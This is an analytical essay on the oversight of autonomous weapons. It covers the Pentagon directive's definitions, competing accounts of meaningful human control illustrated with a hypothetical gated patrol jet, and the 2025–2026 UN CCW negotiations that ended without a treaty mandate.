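The definitions work fairly well for a single aircraft, but they overlap. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that can choose its own targets but is not meant to seems to fit both definitions. This includes Tan's examples, which only doctrine and policy keep semi-autonomous. Such a weapon could avoid senior review because the exemption depends on its intended modes.

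An update could fix this by requiring a technical lock before a capable weapon counts as semi-autonomous. The change to the text would be modest, but it could be expensive for programmes that rely on training and orders. It wouldn't address Bondar and Mande's concern, because a lock on the aircraft doesn't control how a distant command system produced the target.

Schiff's bill defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways that overlap. It changes the directive's "select and engage" to "identify, select, or engage", so a weapon that only identified targets by itself would count as autonomous. But the bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. A CCA that labelled an aircraft hostile and waited for the pilot would fit both definitions. Another bill in the U.S. Congress keeps "select and engage".

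### A policy that can change without Congress

The directive is an internal Pentagon policy, so the department did not need a vote in Congress to issue or change it. The department issued it in 2012, amended it in 2017 and replaced it in 2023, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new edition.

Critics see this as a weakness. After the June order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to US troops, allies and partners if a rapid update to the directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already called for national law, limits on waivers and more transparent reviews. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

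The reply is that policy has to keep up with the technology. The White House says it reviews the directive every year because AI is developing rapidly, and its memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes this as accountability within the chain of command instead of through external regulators. A statute with detailed technical rules could also become outdated and be slow to correct.

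The 2023 revision offers some support for both sides, because it shows that quick changes to an internal policy can improve it or remove a safeguard. According to CSIS, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the revision, had called the directive's fundamental approach "sound" before it was revised. The new edition kept the human-judgment standard, added the geographic limit and set out when a modified weapon needs another review. But it widened the exemptions and dropped the separate rule on lost communications.

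The June memorandum doesn't require the next edition to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that fires unless a person stops it could meet that definition. The memorandum also orders the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a contractor presumably couldn't keep sole control of a weapons gate.

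Congress could put a few basic rules into law and leave the technical details to the Pentagon. Schiff's bill would put much more into law. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act also includes a section on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Under section 1061, Congress currently learns of a waiver after the Pentagon has granted it. The Pentagon can also make a waiver unnecessary by exempting more weapons from review, as it did in 2023 for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

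## Whether gating amounts to meaningful human control

Many governments and campaign groups want a stricter standard than the Pentagon's, one that would keep the use of force under meaningful human control. No treaty defines that phrase, and its supporters disagree about what it requires. An aircraft that fires only when its pilot approves would meet only some versions of the standard. The pilot can stop an attack by withholding approval, and the aircraft can record who approved an attack. But gating doesn't ensure that the pilot understands the target, give the pilot more time to think, or settle who is to blame for a wrong approval.

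### From Article 36 to Geneva

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted international law to require such control over every individual attack. From the start, the group objected both to machines that use force without any human control and to having a person in the loop who presses a button whenever a computer indicates a target, without knowing what is going on.

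The idea of meaningful human control appealed to governments partly because it was vague. They couldn't agree on which weapons were autonomous. Britain's defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do, while the US definition covered weapons already in service. Diplomats could put that dispute aside and discuss how much control people should have over any weapon.

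They have done so mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. The members didn't accept the proposal, but in 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

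In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the Red Cross called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The CCW's members instead told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. During this work, the experts replaced "meaningful human control" in their draft with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording included "judgement", the term the US preferred, and kept the campaigners' term "control" but dropped "meaningful".

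The imagined patrol jet is a convenient test of what the different versions of meaningful human control require. Its gate holds each shot until the pilot approves it. Suppose the gate is also separate from the mission software and keeps a log.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published an influential account of the phrase in 2018. They borrowed from the philosophy of free will, where one view is that people control an action if it responds to reasons and comes from a decision process that is their own. Their version for machines has two conditions:

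- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands its capabilities and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

By itself, the gate responds only to whether a command has permission. Suppose an airliner flies behind the target after the pilot approves the shot. That is a strong reason not to fire, but the gate will still pass the command unless a clear background is one of its conditions. The pilot can withdraw approval, but only after noticing the airliner. The jet therefore meets the tracking condition only as well as the pilot and the sensors allow.

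Tracing requires both an identifiable person and understanding on that person's part. The log supplies a name, which makes the condition look easier to meet, but it can't record understanding. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shootdown, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready didn't realise that a battery would fire. Even a perfect log identifying that officer would not have satisfied the condition.

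Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A weapon with no operator could meet both if it reliably responded to the right reasons and somebody responsible understood it well enough. The account may be correct as philosophy, but it is hard to use as a rule for weapons. Engineers can test whether a missile stays locked without approval, but not whether a weapon responds to every morally relevant feature of a battlefield. People also disagree about which features those are. A government could claim that its weapon met both conditions, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

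### A graded scale of control

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, start from the purpose of human control and give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person catches the machine's mistakes. As an "accountability attractor", the person can answer in court for a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person, rather than a machine, makes the decisions about people's lives.

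They think the amount of control needed for this depends on how the weapon works, its task and its surroundings. Their scale, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, has five levels. The versions of the patrol jet in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | Division of work | The patrol jet at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The pilot picks a radar track and orders a shot |
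| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The pilot picks from a list of hostile tracks |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | The software nominates one track and the pilot approves it |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | The jet fires unless the pilot objects |
| L5 | Software attacks using goals that people set beforehand | The jet may fire at any hostile aircraft in the block |

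Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 by default. Lower levels of human control would be lawful only where states had agreed on an exception. The patrol jet operates at L3, so it does not meet the default even though its pilot approves every shot.

An exception might cover this case. They would consider L3 for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, but a block of sky beside a civilian air corridor probably would not qualify. They would also accept L3 when people have chosen the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They might accept L4 for purely defensive systems that attack equipment. They reject L5 unless the area and time are so tightly limited that humans have, in effect, chosen the target.

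A designer could raise the jet from L3 to L2 by changing the pilot's display and leaving the gate alone, because at both levels the gate blocks weapon release until the pilot approves.

One objection is that the difference between L2 and L3 could be very small in a cockpit, because a hurried pilot may just take the first target on the software's list. Relying on agreed exceptions would prevent governments from exempting themselves, but states that need consensus may take years to agree on even one exception.

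### Control across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, thinks that human control is spread across the whole targeting process, and that concentrating on one operator and one weapon misdescribes how armed forces work. Before a crew takes off, commanders set objectives, analysts identify and check targets, and planners, advised by lawyers, choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. In an ordinary air operation, a pilot may then drop a guided bomb on coordinates that other people supplied, without being able to see what is there. If control depended on what the pilot can judge at the moment of release, many conventional strikes would lack it.

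The gated jet does well on this account because the gate keeps the software's actions in flight consistent with the choices people made before take-off. The pilot's approval adds another layer of control.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN expert group asked governments a similar question: could people in some situations exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target?

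Planning works well for a bridge that analysts have studied for a week, but much less well for an unknown aircraft that appears during a patrol. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this criticism of the Dutch government, which had argued that commanders could exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Spreading control across many people also lets each assume that somebody else checked. Ekelhof's description corrects the idea that pilots used to judge every target for themselves, but common practice may still not be good enough.

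### Judgment and command as alternatives

The US opposes using "control" as the standard because the word may suggest constant human input. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* quotes the US delegation to the UN talks on an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes the weapon recommends. The delegation said this operator would exercise little, if any, judgment, and added that people can also put their judgment into effect through automation.

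The campaign group Article 36 used nearly the same example. It concluded that control has to be meaningful, while the US concluded that control is the wrong requirement. On the US view, a commander who spent a day choosing the patrol's block and targets may have exercised more judgment than the pilot who approved the shot.

Human judgment is harder for outsiders to verify than human control. Anyone with access to an aircraft could test whether it fires without approval, but there is no comparable test of a commander's judgment. A government that decides for itself what level of human judgment is "appropriate" is also unlikely to conclude that it has violated that standard.

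*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. In military doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control mainly means ensuring that orders are carried out. Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out.

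A commander might tell the patrol to keep hostile aircraft out of the block without endangering the corridor. The software would choose how to do it, and the gate would enforce the limits. Flight control on the patrol already works this way. If weapons control did too, a commander could also delegate the decision to fire.

Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of an order, notice when it no longer makes sense and answer for what they do. Software can't be court-martialled for firing on a bus, as a lieutenant can. Hepworth and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. They are also a little unfair to meaningful human control, the idea they want to replace, because neither Ekelhof's version nor the UN experts' draft involves micromanagement. The draft lets people exercise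 control by setting limits in advance.

### Tying autonomy to the map

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, August 2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, argues that human approval of each attack can no longer be the main safeguard. Approval requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and Carey thinks the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement almost suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts operators' links. Where the links survive, operators report more engagements than they can properly review. Carey calls approving a machine's targets in seconds "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature."

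He would move the human decision earlier. Each system would have certified reliability ratings for particular tasks. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each and temporarily cap the autonomy allowed there. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of targets by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly certified system could do so; otherwise, a person would have to take direct control. The aircraft would carry the map and a clock, so it could change modes at a boundary without a radio message. When a time window expired, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

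This is also an authority gate, but it opens for a given place and time instead of when a pilot approves. On the patrol, a commander could classify the block as low-risk for an hour, and the gate would then let the jet fire without further approval. The log would show the name of the commander, who had intelligence reports and time to read them, and that could well be better for assigning responsibility than the name of a hurried pilot.

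The weakness is that the map stays fixed while people move. If a family returns to a farmhouse in a low-risk cell, a drone already in the air and out of contact will still treat the cell as empty. Shorter time windows help only if someone has fresh information for each one. Carey concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work" and that certification guarantees nothing. He also accepts that onboard navigation drifts without outside references, and would bar a system from operating autonomously in any cell where its position was too uncertain.

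Britain once decided against using a simpler form of gating. An early Brimstone missile could search for targets inside a box that an operator had drawn. Using it this way was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

Carey goes too far in claiming that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none. That may be true of rushed approvals, which create false confidence, but not of a gate that keeps the missile locked when the link drops, because no one then claims to have made a judgment. Carey also accepts that approval remains workable in permissive environments and on drones controlled through optical fibre, which can't be jammed. Approval might sometimes be workable too for a CCA flying near its pilot's own jet.

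### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

The ICRC would set different rules for people and objects. Since 2021 it has wanted to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable by design and those that target people. It would allow others under constraints, including human supervision and the ability to intervene. The ICRC (2026) repeated the main points in August in a working paper for the UN talks. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and to restrict the rest to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and fighter jets. A bridge or a house can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it, but under this proposal autonomous weapons could not attack it.

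If the pilot approves each shot at a particular target, the patrol jet isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and these rules wouldn't apply to it. They would apply if the gate let the software choose among hostile aircraft. The jet could still be lawful in that case if it met the other constraints, because an enemy fighter is military by nature and its pilot would presumably not count as a direct target. Sending the jet to look for soldiers on foot would be unlawful, even with a reliable gate and a carefully drawn area.

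The word "designed" could matter for gated weapons, because a drone that usually waits for approval but has a mode for hunting people by itself would presumably be illegal even while that mode was locked. The drones that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode" may have been like this.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). One argument for such a line comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who writes that even in war, killing people has to be compatible with recognising them as persons. When a machine picks the victim, in an important sense nobody has decided that this person should die.

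Susanne Burri, also a philosopher, replies that a machine following its program shows no more disrespect than a lion hunting its prey. But someone chose to send the machine, which isn't true of a lion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin objects on more practical grounds that machines without fear or anger might one day comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. He admitted that this would require solving "daunting problems", including much better target recognition. If those problems were solved, a ban could lead to more deaths. Sparrow's argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on whether machines or soldiers make more mistakes.

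The line between people and objects also gives some odd results. A soldier walking beside a truck would be safe from an autonomous weapon, while the driver could die in an attack on the truck. A practical reason to accept this is that a sensor can recognise an army truck far more easily than it can determine whether a man on foot is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender.

### A name in the log

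Some of the disagreement about gates comes from treating control as a single thing. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more exact definition. A commander has control over an outcome if there is an order that meets two requirements:

- If the commander gives the order, the outcome happens, in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander doesn't give the order, the outcome doesn't happen, again in all relevantly similar situations.

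Suppose the outcome is that the patrol jet's missile destroys a hostile aircraft. If the pilot withholds approval, a working gate prevents the launch, so the second requirement is met. If the pilot approves, the missile launches, but it destroys a hostile aircraft only if the software identified the target correctly. The gate therefore gives the pilot much more control over whether the missile launches than over what it hits.

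The pilot's understanding of the system therefore matters as much as the authority gate. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control.

A pilot might approve an attack in good faith on what turns out to be a civilian aircraft. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and this pilot had neither. The programmers can argue that they never chose a target, and the officials who reviewed the weapon that they couldn't foresee every situation. Even with a complete log, there may be nobody a court could convict. The state might owe compensation, but that wouldn't hold any person criminally responsible. Conversely, investigators could blame the pilot because the pilot's name is the one in the log.

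Burri would look to the commander, who should send such a weapon only where the conditions for a justified attack are met. This is sensible when the commander can predict what the weapon will do, but less convincing when its software changes every few weeks, since a commander could honestly say that the latest version behaved in a way nobody had explained. The log would be more useful if it also recorded what the pilot saw, how long the pilot had and who set the permissions. Investigators could then judge whether the approval was reasonable and, if it wasn't, examine decisions made higher up.

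### The UN draft on human control

The *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems was a provisional draft, dated 18 December, that the group later changed. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator set the parameters of its targets, so a CCA that fired at whatever matched "pilot-defined parameters" would be included.

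The word "can" in the draft raises the same question as it does in the Pentagon's directive. A jet with a lock outside its mission software arguably can't engage a target by itself, while a jet restrained only by orders can. The draft doesn't address this case.

Under the draft, context-appropriate human judgement and control is "needed" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law, and states "should" provide it through a list of measures. None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack, though a gate could help with all of them.

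| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What a gate could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations | Hold the release until someone answers | Make the assessment |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Refuse commands outside the limits | Set sensible limits |
| The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Keep the parameters out of the software's reach | Decide when to change them |
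| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | Lock the weapons | Notice the need in time |
| Use only inside a defined perimeter and against military objects | Enforce the perimeter | Establish that the object is military |

The draft also calls for understandable interfaces, training and measures against automation bias, which are closer to what the pilot needs. A gated jet that requires approval for every shot would go further than the draft on approval, but could still fall short on interfaces if the pilot had a bad display.

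The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Opposition from the US and Russia had made this look uncertain even on the day, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report to diplomats the following week and called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. These remarks are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

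According to another United Nations transcript, the report requires "control and human judgment". Türkiye said there that, in its reading, the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. If other governments read it the same way, a gate that allowed weapons access across a whole area for a whole afternoon could satisfy the requirement.

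### The November 2026 review conference

Supporters of a treaty had high hopes for the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August the UN and the ICRC had said it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The number of countries calling the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations had risen from 42 a year earlier to more than 70 by September, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that even the weakened final report was a good enough basis.

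The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia. The US favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

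The members instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group must also recommend whether that instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Because the group decides by consensus, any single state can still stop the instrument from becoming a treaty.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording was cut back over the week. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but gives the most detailed account of the last night. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on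 Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The verb "elaborate" gives some reason for optimism. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted one. But unlike the current mandate, that one named a convention from the beginning. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Three days later, its president took the matter to the UN Security Council in a statement whose title includes the demand that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026).

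Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW's limits on landmines did this when they negotiated a separate ban, which opened for signature in 1997. The US and Russia never joined it, and they could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. If the US stayed out, the treaty would not bind the US Air Force, though it might restrict how allies that had joined could take part in missions with American CCAs.
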